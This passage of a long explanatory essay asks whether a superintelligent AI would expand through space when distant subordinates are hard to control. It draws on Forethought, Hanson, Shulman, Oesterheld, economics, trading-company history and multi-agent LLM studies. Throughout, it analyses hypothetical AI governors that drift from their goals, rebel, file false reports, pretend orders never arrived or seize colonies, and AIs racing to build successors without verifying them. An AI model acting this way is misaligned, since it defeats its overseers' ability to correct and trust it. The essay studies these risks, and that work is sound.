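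A guard that protects property also protects whatever division of property it starts with. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that in the scenario, permanent rights over cosmic resources end up reflecting the distribution of wealth from before AGI. The objection is to the rules rather than the guard, but a reliable guard would make bad rules very hard to escape.

### Forethought's own doubts

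Forethought shares this fear of getting the rules wrong. If the code forbids too much and is hard to change, it may permanently block moral and social progress. If it forbids too little, somebody will find a way around it, and if it is too easy to change, somebody will rewrite it. Identical guards could also share a flaw that affects every colony at once. Forethought wants people to reflect for a long time before they settle on a final version, if they ever do.

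The paper also accepts that some people would find such a future less valuable, however well the guards behaved, because it conflicts with their ideas of freedom, self-determination or privacy. A guard might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its system. Surveillance could vary with the danger, so that a few people might evade galactic taxes but nobody could experiment with destroying the universe.

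The guards could switch themselves off once colonists had settled every reachable star and the expansion of the universe had cut the galaxies off from one another. A catastrophe in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest. Forethought thinks that most lives might be lived after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. It admits that switching off the guards would leave nothing to prevent astronomical suffering in an isolated galaxy.

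Forethought supports the scheme but would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow code. It wouldn't trust any present government with this power, since technology for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stay within a precise remit. Even a Ruler that didn't care about its colonists' freedom would need much the same guarantee, because a guard that exceeded its remit could take over the colony.

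### Expanding first to stop runaways

The stay-at-home Ruler and Hanson's government, which bans colonies, both have to prevent everyone else from leaving. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear. They were studying why we see no aliens at the Future of Humanity Institute, and wanted to know what might make a civilisation expand even if most of its members had no interest in space.

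A group might want to leave, perhaps to escape oppression or because it believed in colonisation. If it left fast enough, it might never be caught. Suppose the fugitives travel at 98 per cent of light speed, and the police set out ten years later at 99 per cent. Even without the expansion of the universe, the chase would take 980 years and cover about 970 light years. Over longer distances, the expansion can carry the fugitives out of reach. They could also scatter in every direction and count on some of their ships escaping.

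Armstrong and Sandberg think the best way to prevent this is to get there first. The dominant group would send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe, even if it had no other use for it. The probes could sit there unobtrusively, perhaps indefinitely, and stop anyone from making unauthorised changes. Armstrong went further in *Silence in the sky*, an article for Oxford University, where he told Gillespie that pre-emption is "perhaps the best reason for expansion". Finnveden and colleagues make the compatible point that unauthorised space travel would probably stop being a danger once an institution controlled all the accessible resources in space.

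*Hidden universal expansion*, a later post about a paper on sleeping civilisations, suggests that an expanding civilisation would hide from aliens until it had surrounded them, because any who fled could use their time in flight to develop technology against their pursuers. Runaway colonists would have the same opportunity.

Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan would also make the probes easier to control. In many models of colonisation, settlers hop from star to star. With hops of five light years, crossing 50,000 light years would take 10,000 generations of colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg would instead launch probes from home directly to every reachable galaxy, and from one star there to all the others. At the extreme, only two steps would separate home from any colony. Goals would have far fewer chances to change between generations, although each probe would still have to last through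 a very long flight.

But the police are subordinates too, so a Ruler that stays at home because it trusts nothing beyond its reach can't fill the universe with armed probes. A probe that only has to guard an empty star system might be simpler and easier to trust than a governor, but it would have to defeat whatever arrived, possibly including another superintelligence. Armstrong's argument therefore gives a Ruler little reason to expand unless it can build loyal guards, in which case the reason is strong. The argument also matters less if nobody around the Ruler wants to leave.

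### What the guards would cost

Carrying the guards would take little extra energy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the self-copying part of a probe weighs 30 grams, and that the data for its AI and blueprints would take up no more than a few of those grams. In their fusion-powered design, which travels at 80 per cent of light speed, most of the launch mass is fuel for slowing down, and each extra gram of cargo adds about 450 kilograms at launch. A three-gram guard would make the probe a tenth heavier. They estimate that launching the whole fleet would take at most six hours of the Sun's total output, so the guards would add at most about 36 minutes. Much heavier probes would need far more energy, and Armstrong and Sandberg say that their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust are the weakest part of the design.

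A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* guesses that, after arrival, the guard might be able to hold an otherwise empty star system against later probes with a couple of thousand tons of observatories and industry. Guarding a busy colony would take much more.

Finnveden and colleagues estimate what it would cost to give every human a full-time AI watcher. In 2022, renting eight chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year per person. That is more than most people earn, but the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten more years at those rates, a watcher would cost between about $300 and $14,600 a year. They conclude that surveillance would take up only a small fraction of what an AI economy could produce.

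That works because they expect there to be far more loyal AI systems than people to watch. But the workers in the Ruler's colonies would be AI systems too. If each one needed a watcher as large as itself, half of a colony's computing power would go to surveillance. The real share should be lower, since a supervisor can check a result without repeating all the work, and the Ruler might trust most of its workers. The share would rise if the watchers also needed watching.

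Forethought also suggests holding the probes back until people have chosen the guards' design and rules, and possibly until science is close to complete, so that the guards know what to look for. A thousand-year wait would add only 0.04 per cent to the 2.5-million-year journey to Andromeda. But everyone else would have to wait too, so the plan needs a version of Hanson's ban that lasts only until the guards are ready. A single fast probe that left before then could found colonies that no guard would ever reach.

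## The case that expansion would continue after control is lost

A colony that escaped control would still have a star's energy and the plans for the ship that founded it. So even if control fails with distance, expansion might continue, led by different agents with different goals.

### How a race picks its winners

Robin Hanson's 2021 post described a government that bans colonies. His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) modeled what might happen if nobody could enforce such a ban. In the model, ships called seeds travel between "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands safely grows a colony from local resources, and the colony later launches its own seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it. Colonies govern themselves, and their values either differ from the start or change along the way. Technology has stopped improving, so nobody can win by inventing a better engine.

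Suppose two families of colonies both send ships five light years at a time at half of light speed, so every flight takes ten years. The first family spends 90 years at each star before launching, perhaps because it likes to build more there, and the second spends 80. The first therefore advances five light years every 100 years, and the second does so every 90. When the second family has travelled 50,000 light years, the first is 5,000 light years behind and finds the best stars ahead already occupied. The first family has lost its place at the frontier even though nobody attacked it or changed its mind.

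The faster family will in turn fall behind any of its own members that find a way to go faster still. Hanson turns this into a condition. Let *x* be the distance a seed flies, *T* the time from one landing to the next, and *G* the average number of seeds from each colony that survive the flight. At the very edge there are plenty of empty oases, so each survivor can found a colony. If *G* is above 1, the colonists have growth to spare. Some of them could launch a little earlier with fewer seeds, or aim a little farther and lose more on the way, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would then pull ahead. The frontier settles down only when its colonists

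maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1,

and have traded so much growth for speed that *G* is exactly 1. A colony might launch a trillion seeds, of which one, on average, survives to found another colony.

These odds make tough seeds valuable. Suppose seeds face the same risk in every light year, and one in a trillion survives the flight. If the colonists halve the risk per light year, one in a million survives, because the new odds for the whole trip are the square root of the old ones. They should therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on a seed that is twice as tough.

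Hanson finds that, if the risk per light year is constant, frontier colonies wait until their local growth has started to slow, then put everything they can into the next launch. The winners are therefore not simply the most impatient colonists. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier mainly value whatever keeps them there.

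### Why home could not call them back

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which makes the argument with almost no mathematics, explains why threats from home would stop working. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send a richer and more advanced fleet after any colony that misbehaves. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, the pursuers lose that advantage. In a March 1998 mailing-list discussion of the model, Hanson wrote that the cost of catching colonists who slip ahead of the colonization wave rises roughly exponentially with their lead.

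Hanson describes an arrangement that would prevent this. A strong central government could ensure for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality, with each working to stop any change in its neighbours, descendants and future self. That personality would then determine how fast everyone expanded. This is close to the stable goals that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, so Hanson's model gives no reason to think their scheme would fail. The model covers the case where enough colonies turn out differently and get far enough away.

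The model also works only if goals are fairly stable. If the descendants of a fast colony stopped valuing speed, they would lose their lead. Goals must therefore vary enough for selection to act on them, but descendants must still resemble their ancestors. When somebody on the mailing list suggested that mutations would turn some pioneers into squatters, Hanson found this plausible but said it wasn't clear how much mutation there would be. In the 2008 version, he gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

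Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives evolutionary pressure plenty of time to act. Long-range colonisation involves few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which could put only two steps between home and any colony, selection would have almost no opportunity to act. Hanson's 2008 version assumes that no seed can cross a million light years quickly and reliably in a single voyage, which rules out such a plan.

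### Racing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied to Hanson in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as quickly as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can travel at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start to build the societies they want.

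The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do after the race. Any probe that can found a colony already needs an AI, star charts and a huge library of technical knowledge. Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might increase the stored data by one part in a billion. The instructions could even be a single order to obey later messages. Since data is only a small part of a probe's mass, he suggests that they might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years, a gap that light covers in less than four days. Uneven distances between stars or a few meteorite collisions would affect the race far more.

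The accelerating expansion of the universe puts all but a finite region out of reach, so the race between the Locusts and the Eudaimonians ends before the Eudaimonians' one-in-a-trillion handicap matters. Without that limit, in an infinite universe with stars everywhere, the handicap would eventually be fatal. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead and could surround the Eudaimonians.

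The Eudaimonians would also have to burn resources to keep up. Shulman accepts this, and thinks they would do it willingly early on, when burning one star for speed might win them many others. Burning another star would gain them less as the universe filled up. A Locust base left behind the frontier might still dismantle a solar system to build a rocket with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up. The Eudaimonians would have stopped well before that, and would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached.

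Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists who controlled a large share of the early frontier, if they had the foresight and self-control to compete as hard as everyone else first. He had similarly argued in 2008 that colonists who sometimes left a few people behind could stay competitive for a long time, and that those few could turn an abandoned region into a thriving one. Selection would act only weakly against this habit. Conquering even a moderately developed region would not be worth the effort, so its first settlers could keep it. In that case, most of the settled universe would belong to the frontier colonists who had left people behind.

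Two civilisations that wanted to use the stars for something would both gain by agreeing to race more slowly and waste less. The Locusts would have no reason to join such an agreement, because they want the race itself.

### What the reply assumes about goals

For billions of years, a Eudaimonian probe would behave just like a Locust probe, except for carrying an instruction it had not yet used. If it lost the instruction, it and its descendants would race just as well. Nothing would restore the instruction once it was lost, though hardly anything in the race would select against it.

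Shulman replies that error correction should make serious mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. As with the goals in *AGI and Lock-in*, error correction protects the stored instruction but doesn't guarantee that the probes will keep following it.

The more generations there are, the more reliably each must pass on the instruction. Suppose that each generation has a chance *q* of losing the instruction, that a family never recovers it, and that losing it doesn't affect speed. After *n* generations, the expected share of families that still have it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in a million, 99 per cent of families still have the instruction after 10,000 generations. If *q* is one in a thousand, only about one family in 22,000 does, although 99.8 per cent would still have it after two generations.

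Checking whether colonies have kept their goals could slow expansion much more than carrying the instructions would. If a family with a 100-year cycle spent one extra year per cycle checking its new colonies, it would be about 500 light years behind after a race of 50,000 light years. A family that didn't care what its descendants wanted could skip the check. Shulman could reply that mature technology leaves little to check, because each colony copies a proven design, but that helps an agent much less if its rivals are still inventing better designs.

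### Rivals and unverified successors

Even an agent with no rivals at home might face this pressure. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single agent or government that can control how everything under it evolves. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a singleton AI on Earth might still expect competition from aliens, and so might hurry to build more powerful successors before fully verifying that they shared its goals. The goals could drift as a result.

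Oesterheld argues in *Self-improvement races*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that an AI can improve faster if it accepts changes that will probably preserve its goals as well as those that are certain to. Many more changes will probably preserve its goals than are certain to, so it has more improvements to choose from than an AI that insists on certainty.

Computer science gives some support to the idea that certainty takes a lot of resources. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, which would include pursuing a particular goal. Oesterheld acknowledges that an AI could still restrict itself to changes it can prove safe. But it might lose to a rival that tried changes and kept those that seemed to work.

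He compares this to an arms race in which two countries are each so afraid of the other winning that they spend almost nothing on making their AI safe. The problem could be worse between AIs. A human government might prefer a foreign victory to an uncontrolled AI, since most humans want fairly similar things, but an AI facing a rival with alien goals might think it had little to lose by risking an uncontrolled AI of its own. But Oesterheld suggests that AIs might be better than humans at negotiating a compromise.

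The Ruler could not negotiate with aliens it had never met, but it might have plenty of time. If the nearest rivals are a billion light years away, it would lose very little territory by spending an extra thousand years checking a successor. It would be under strong pressure to hurry only if it expected to meet a rival soon, or thought it would lose a great deal with each small delay.

### A mind that comes apart

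The Ruler might also lose its unity even if it never sent out a disloyal ship. As a mind spreads out, signals take longer to cross it, and its parts may become unable to share enough information to think as one. Each part would have to act on what it knew locally, and might eventually act against the others. Distance would matter more to a faster mind. If it thought a million times as fast as a human, the 2.6 seconds that light takes to reach the Moon and return would feel like a month.

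Palladium's 2023 essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that even parts of a singleton with the same ultimate values would come into conflict. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities within one country all have their own politics, because each has practical interests that the others don't share. An external enemy can make them cooperate, but a singleton has none, so its parts would compete for power. Any wars between them would destroy values that didn't help somebody win.

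The essay predicts this even if the singleton starts out perfectly united. For example, if it can't tell whether heavy industry or self-replicating nanotechnology would serve it better, it may have to build both on a large scale to find out, and the two would then compete for space and resources.

This argument relies heavily on analogies with human institutions. Army officers have careers that depend on the army's budget, but copies that want a certain outcome, whoever brings it about, have no careers to protect. They might still disagree about the best way to get there, but they could settle that with the dispute procedure that Finnveden and colleagues suggest. Even if the copies lost contact and none could command all the others, they might still share a goal.

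*God Hates Singletons* dismisses the hope that AIs could read each other's code and prove that they would cooperate. It argues that results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and that researchers who spent years looking for a suitable design gave up. Neither point is decisive. The theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but two programs might be simple enough to check each other, especially if they were designed to. And a superintelligence might succeed where a small group of human researchers failed.

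Another objection is that small conflicts don't have to grow into large ones. Engineers keep very complicated systems running with low failure rates, and a superintelligence could devote far more resources to backups and repairs. Those who expect control to fail reply that accidents tend to happen where nobody thought to look. Boeing's 737 Max was under close scrutiny after two fatal crashes, yet in 2024 a panel blew out of one in flight because workers had left out the bolts. This shows that scrutiny can miss things, but because most aircraft still land safely, it is weak evidence that an expanding mind must lose control of its subordinates.

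If humans can see the danger, the Ruler presumably can too. It might decide to stay small enough to remain one mind, as in the case for staying at home. That would be safe only if no less unified, less cautious rival was likely to take the territory instead. An approaching rival might help hold the Ruler together, if *God Hates Singletons* is right about external enemies, but it might also push the Ruler towards the risky successors that Oesterheld describes.

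### Whose expansion would it be?

In all these scenarios, machines descended from the Ruler's ships go on spreading, but their goals may differ from the Ruler's. An astronomer watching from outside would not see this expansion as limited, but the Ruler might. Similarly, the owner of the flat abroad wouldn't think her property had grown if her caretaker sold the flat and used the money to build a chain of hotels.

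Whether a superintelligence would keep expanding after losing control of its colonies depends on what it values. If it wanted its successors to flourish, whatever they cared about, it could count every colony as a success. It could also skip most of the checks on its subordinates, which would help it in a race to expand. An agent that wanted theorems proved would count only the colonies that were still proving them.

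Even so, losing most of the colonies might not make expansion a bad choice. Suppose, as before, that the Ruler's home is worth *V* and a completely loyal expansion would add 99*V*. If only one colony in a hundred stayed loyal, the Ruler would still gain 0.99*V*, almost doubling what it had. This assumes that the value of the expansion is shared equally among the colonies and that the other ninety-nine leave the Ruler alone. If they attacked it, expansion could leave it worse off.

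The Ruler might also gain by following the racers more slowly. In his 1998 paper, Hanson suggests that frontier colonists would leave most starlight and much of the matter in stars unused, because large engineering projects would take too long to be worthwhile. A slower wave with other goals could use these resources, unless the racers had left settlers behind to claim them. By his figures, a wave travelling at 79 per cent of the racers' speed could reach about half the volume they did.

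## How much a distant subordinate must decide for itself

So far the Ruler's colonies have all had governors with wide powers, which create most of the danger. The Ruler could instead send detailed orders from home, but these would be based on outdated information. It could also send machines too simple to rebel, but these would handle surprises badly. How much the Ruler must delegate depends on how quickly conditions in the colony change and how far the governor's aims differ from its own.

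### Giving up control to someone who knows more

Managers in firms face a similar choice, which Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe as a trade-off between losing control and losing information. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares asking a better-informed subordinate for advice with letting the subordinate decide. He finds that the principal does better by letting the subordinate decide, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

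Suppose, for example, that a colony must choose what share of its energy to put into industry, from 0 to 1. Only the governor can see the right share for the Ruler, who is at home and considers every value equally likely. The governor always wants a share 0.1 higher than the right one. The Ruler's loss is the square of the error, so if the governor decides, the loss is always 0.01.

If the Ruler asks for the right share and then decides, the governor has a reason to add 0.1 to its answer. The Ruler expects this and subtracts it, so the governor adds more, and exact reports soon become worthless. The Ruler can still believe a vague report, and the best arrangement is for the governor to reveal only whether the right share is above or below 0.3. The Ruler then picks 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range, and loses about 0.031 on average, three times the loss from letting the governor decide.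 Keeping control is better only if the governor's bias is above roughly 0.29, and at that level its reports are so unreliable that the Ruler should ignore them and pick 0.5.

This calculation includes no light delay, so even a Ruler who could talk to its governor instantly might prefer to let it decide. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A veto from another star would also add years of waiting.

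Dessein's main result assumes that the principal knows the subordinate's bias. The Ruler instead worries that its governor might agree with it about nearly everything but want the opposite in some rare situation. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof explain that when the conflict depends on something only the subordinate can see, either delegating the decision or keeping it may work better.

In a laboratory test of a case like this, a manager and a worker chose among projects A, B and C, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned 120 points from A and 10 from C, the worker earned the reverse, and B gave each of them 80. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow a free choice if the chance of agreement is above 70 per cent. Below that, the manager should forbid C, and below about 52 per cent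 should forbid B as well, leaving only A. When the chance of agreement is 60 per cent, for example, forbidding C earns the manager 70 points on average, compared with 60 from a free choice.

The people playing managers did impose tighter restrictions when their interests and the workers' were further apart. But they often kept the decision and relied on the worker's message, which was more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they conflicted. This doesn't help the Ruler much, because a governor that behaved like these workers would report honestly on everything except its plans to rebel. Forbidding a few options looks more promising, and it is roughly what Forethought's guards would do, although a ban in another galaxy, unlike one in a laboratory, would need enforcing.

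### When the order arrives too late

To include the effect of distance, suppose the best setting for a colony's industry drifts at random, as if a coin toss each year decided whether it moved up or down. Nobody can predict the direction, but the average squared change from its starting value grows by the same amount, *s*², each year.

A colony *d* light years away sends a report, which takes *d* years to reach home, and the order takes another *d* years to come back. The order therefore suits the conditions of 2*d* years earlier, and following it costs 2*ds*² on average. A governor on the spot can see current conditions but chooses a setting that differs by *b* from what the Ruler would want. This costs *b*² at any distance. Delegation is therefore better beyond

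*d* = *b*² / (2*s*²).

With *s*² = 1 and *b*² = 20, the two cost the same at 10 light years.

| Distance in light years | Cost of orders from home | Cost of a governor |
|---|---|---|
| 4.25 (Proxima) | 8.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 20 |

A better governor shortens the break-even distance. If the Ruler halves *b*, delegation is the better choice beyond 2.5 light years. Faster change also shortens the distance, so a colony of fast-thinking machines that transformed itself every few months would need its own governor almost anywhere outside the home system.

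Past the break-even distance, the loss from control per colony stops rising. A colony worth 50 to the Ruler without that loss is worth 30 with it, whether it is 10 light years away or 10 billion. In this model, the need for control therefore reduces what the Ruler gets from each colony but doesn't limit how far the Ruler should expand, unless a colony is worth less than the loss from using a governor. If each colony is worth only 12 before any loss, the Ruler should settle only those within six light years and run them from home.

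The model's most important omission is rebellion. Its governor is always off by the same modest amount and never seizes the colony or attacks its neighbours. If each governor also had a one-in-a-million chance of rebelling, and a rebellion caused a loss of 100 million, the expected loss from delegation would rise by 100 and the break-even distance would rise from 10 to 60 light years. The loss still wouldn't grow with distance, but if the Ruler could lose everything in one rebellion, hardly any colony would be worth founding. Orders from home would not remove this danger, because a subordinate able to carry out complicated orders might also be able to ignore them.

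The model also assumes that the governor's bias never grows and that conditions wander without limit. But some conditions always return towards an average. If a fixed setting had a long-run average loss of only 15, that would be below the governor's 20 at every distance, and the Ruler could leave standing instructions instead.

### What a rover decides

Engineers already deal with a small version of this on Mars, where an answer from Earth can take up to 44 minutes. With that delay, a rover that stopped for instructions at every rock could receive them at most thirteen times in a ten-hour working day. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) discusses a paper by Andreas Hein, of the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, and the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter about AI on interstellar probes. It notes that rovers can already adjust to hazards without help from Earth. But many faults still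 require slow exchanges with Earth. When something goes wrong on board, a spacecraft may switch to a "safe mode", stop most of its work and wait for instructions.

People on Earth choose what a rover should study, while the rover finds its own way around the rocks. This division makes sense in the model if each kind of decision has its own *s*². The right way around a rock changes with every metre, but the reason for visiting a crater may stay the same for months. The Ruler could likewise decide what a colony is for and leave the governor to decide where to put the power stations. If the right answer to a question drifted so slowly that *s*² was 0.001 per year, with *b*² still at 20, the Ruler could decide it from home for any colony within 10,000 light years.

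Waiting for help is a bad plan even at the nearest star. A probe that went into safe mode at Proxima would wait at least eight and a half years for instructions, and one 50,000 light years away would wait at least 100,000. Hein and Baxter expect even an early probe to Alpha Centauri to make some decisions itself. It would have to enter orbit in a double-star system, release smaller probes and decide which of them could use the radio link. Its makers could still give it specific objectives, because they would have studied the target from afar before launch.

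However, rovers are weak evidence about loyalty. A rover might drive into a sand trap by mistake, but it has no goals of its own that could conflict with its operators' goals.

### Captains and fur traders

The old trading companies had to cope with both slow messages and employees who had plans of their own. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) uses ships' logs, letters and ledgers to trace 4,572 voyages by the English East India Company between 1601 and 1833. The company's ships and trading posts in Asia were often 6,000 miles from London, or six to eight months away by ship. After somebody reported a dishonest captain, years could pass before the directors punished him.

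Many captains took advantage of this. They used the company's ships to trade for themselves between Asian ports instead of returning to England as ordered. Some deliberately missed the season for rounding the Cape of Good Hope to keep trading. The company gave up on trade within Asia in 1680 and left it to individuals.

The captains' disobedience was useful because their detours joined together Asia's loosely connected regional markets. Erikson and Bearman argue that the company's later dominance rested on this network, which nobody in London had planned. Emily Erikson developed the argument in her book *Between Monopoly and Free Trade*. According to Ruef's (2015) review of the book, she estimates that captains chose nearly half of their ports on information from other crews and less than a fifth on formal orders. The company had started with about a tenth of the capital of its Dutch rival,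 but by the 1720s and 1730s its share price and trade had fared much better than the Dutch company's.

Ruef questions the method because orders often let a captain choose among a region's ports, but Erikson counts each of these as an order to visit the region's largest English trading post. Her figures may therefore understate how obedient captains were. Ruef also notes that Erikson has no matching record of Dutch routes, which makes it harder to show that private trade explains the difference between the companies.

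In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990), the economic historians Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas show that the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in northern Canada, understood the problem of controlling distant managers and used employment contracts, control systems and a suitable social structure to reduce it. Earlier historians had argued that communications were too slow for any chartered company to control its managers. The University of Oxford's *Case Study #10* adds that the company gave the managers of its trading posts generous yearly rewards, partly to discourage them from trading for themselves.

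*Covenant Servants*, an article in the journal *Manitoba History*, describes Hudson's Bay Company employees who still trapped or traded for themselves and split the proceeds with the company or with the captain of the supply ship. But in *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) fitted a principal-agent model to the company's records and concluded that the company "had control of its managers".

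The two companies show that an organisation can prosper for a long time without closely supervising its distant employees. It can pay them enough to stay mostly honest, or it can be lucky that their cheating helps the business. But both cases make the Ruler's prospects look better than they are, because a governor with a star of its own would need nothing from home. A fur trader, by contrast, depended on London for his salary and supplies, and a captain who had made a fortune in Asia presumably wanted to spend it in England.

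The East India Company eventually regained control of its captains, largely by putting more of its own power near them rather than by speeding up its letters. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, it gained far more resources and began to build a colonial government in the region. Growing competition also helped by making private trade less profitable. For the Ruler, putting power near its subordinates would mean placing a guard in each colony, which raises doubts about who would watch the guard.

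### Teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on whether AI agents work better under a central coordinator, covering 260 combinations of language model, task and team structure. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another. Independent agents work alone, and the system simply joins their answers together. All the teams had the same tools and matched computing budgets. The table compares three kinds of team with a single agent on three of the six sets of tasks.

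| Task | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, but crafting has to be done in a strict order. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall, while the teams used up their budgets discussing these steps. On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

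Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' written records how much extra work their coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, apparently because the coordinator caught mistakes before they spread. These figures are weaker evidence for supervision than they appear, because the measure did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, and the gap in the share of tasks failed was far smaller.

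The coordinators in that study did not have to keep up with a changing world. *ROAR* (2026) uses a multiplayer shooting game to test what happens when they do. When the game waits for each side to move, teams under central control do better, because one model can see what every player sees and plan for all of them. When the game runs in real time, the advantage shrinks, and at the 40-millisecond setting it disappears or reverses. The central model has more to read and write, so some of its orders are out of date by the time it gives them. This fits the distance example, although the delay here comes from thinking rather than travel.

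Central control can also fail when there is no deadline. *DynaHMRC* (2026) compares a centrally planned team of robots with one whose members plan for themselves, and the central planner does worse as the team grows. In one run, it misjudged the team's progress, and all the robots stood idle while an object was still missing. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), a single decision-maker usually benefited from having everyone's information. But on a task-allocation problem, two of the models, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, did worse with one fully informed decision-maker than with several agents discussing the problem.

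A superintelligent Ruler might make few of these mistakes. But it could not avoid stale information, so the shooting game result is the most relevant to it. None of these experiments tests loyalty, because the agents on each team all worked on the same task.

### Forged orders and silent colonies

If a Ruler keeps some decisions at home, its orders must reach the colony, and the colony must be able to tell that they are genuine, because even a trustworthy governor could obey a forged order. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion* mentions quantum encryption as a safeguard, but ordinary cryptography already offers considerable protection.

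One method is a digital signature. The Ruler keeps a secret key and gives every ship a matching public key. A governor can use the public key to check that an order was signed with the secret key, but not to sign orders itself. Most such schemes are secure only if some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. That may be a risky assumption for an empire that has to last millions of years and might meet another superintelligence.

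Keys shared in advance can avoid this assumption. Before a ship leaves, the Ruler gives it a long list of random numbers and keeps a copy. Each message then carries a short tag, calculated from the message and a fresh number from the list. Somebody without the list has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of guessing a 128-bit tag, and in a well-designed scheme even unlimited computing power barely improves those odds. At 16 bytes of key per message, the 2,770 messages that Olson calculates the Milky Way could exchange with NGC 300 would use about 44 kilobytes. The Ruler would also number and date its messages, so that the ship could recognize an old order that somebody had recorded and sent again.

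One drawback of shared keys is that the governor, which holds the same list as the Ruler, could make a valid tag for an order the Ruler never sent. It therefore couldn't use the tag to prove to a neighbouring colony that home had approved its plans, whereas a signature could prove this.

The Ruler can't use either method to check whether a governor is loyal. A governor whose goals change still has its keys, so its false reports will pass every check. If an enemy captures the colony and its keys, the enemy's reports will pass too. The owner of the flat abroad can recognise her caretaker's handwriting, but she can't tell from it whether he visited the flat.

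Obedient colonies also create a security risk, because anyone who stole the Ruler's key could give orders to all of them. The Ruler could reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several keys kept in different places, or by building colonies that refuse certain orders no matter who signs them. But a colony that can refuse orders has more autonomy, and it might refuse a genuine order from the Ruler.

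Cryptography can't make a message arrive. The Ruler could send orders by several routes, by narrow laser beams that are hard to block, or by ship. It could also ask each colony to report on a fixed schedule, so that it would notice if the reports stopped. But it would notice only after the light delay, and the silence could mean that an enemy is jamming the signal, the colony is dead, or the governor has stopped reporting on purpose.

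The Ruler must therefore decide in advance what a governor should do when the orders stop. If the governor must wait, anyone who can jam its receiver can paralyse the colony. If it gains wider powers when it hears nothing, a disloyal governor can claim that no orders arrived. Sealed orders would help in emergencies that the Ruler foresaw, but in any others the governor would have to use its own judgement just when a mistake could do the most harm.

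### Machines too simple to rebel

The forum contributor's stay-at-home Ruler would avoid much of this by sending out only mindless machines. If it ever moved to a younger or larger star, it might leave an automatic power station around the old one.

Simple machines are best suited to tasks that standing instructions can cover. A telescope or a solar collector faces a fairly narrow range of conditions, and a superintelligence could prepare it for most of them before launch. Hein and Baxter's "Explorer" probe is a more capable machine of this sort. It could make spare parts or even new equipment on the way, but it has a specific mission and doesn't choose its own goals.

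Running a whole star system would be much harder to plan in advance. If the right action depended on 100 separate yes-or-no facts, a complete list of instructions would need more than 10³⁰ entries. The Ruler could shorten the list with general rules, but the machine would then have to work out how they applied to each new case. The better it did this, the closer it would come to being a governor.

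Expansion also requires machines that can build more machines. Hein and Baxter say that any practically useful self-replicating machine would need considerable computing power and very sophisticated manufacturing. Replication doesn't always require intelligence, since bacteria do it without any, but bacteria live where their food is. A probe has to find ore, refine it and build a spacecraft in a place that nobody has visited. Hein and Baxter's "Philosopher" probe would do this by choosing its strategy on arrival and designing what it needed. In a story by Baxter, a probe builds a power station at Alpha Centauri whose beam slows later ships, so that they can carry more cargo and less fuel. Centauri Dreams raises the question of whether a Philosopher probe that could improve itself might alter itself enough to endanger its mission or its makers.

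A mindless power station can't betray the Ruler, but a colony that simple would be easy to steal because it could do little to stop a clever intruder.

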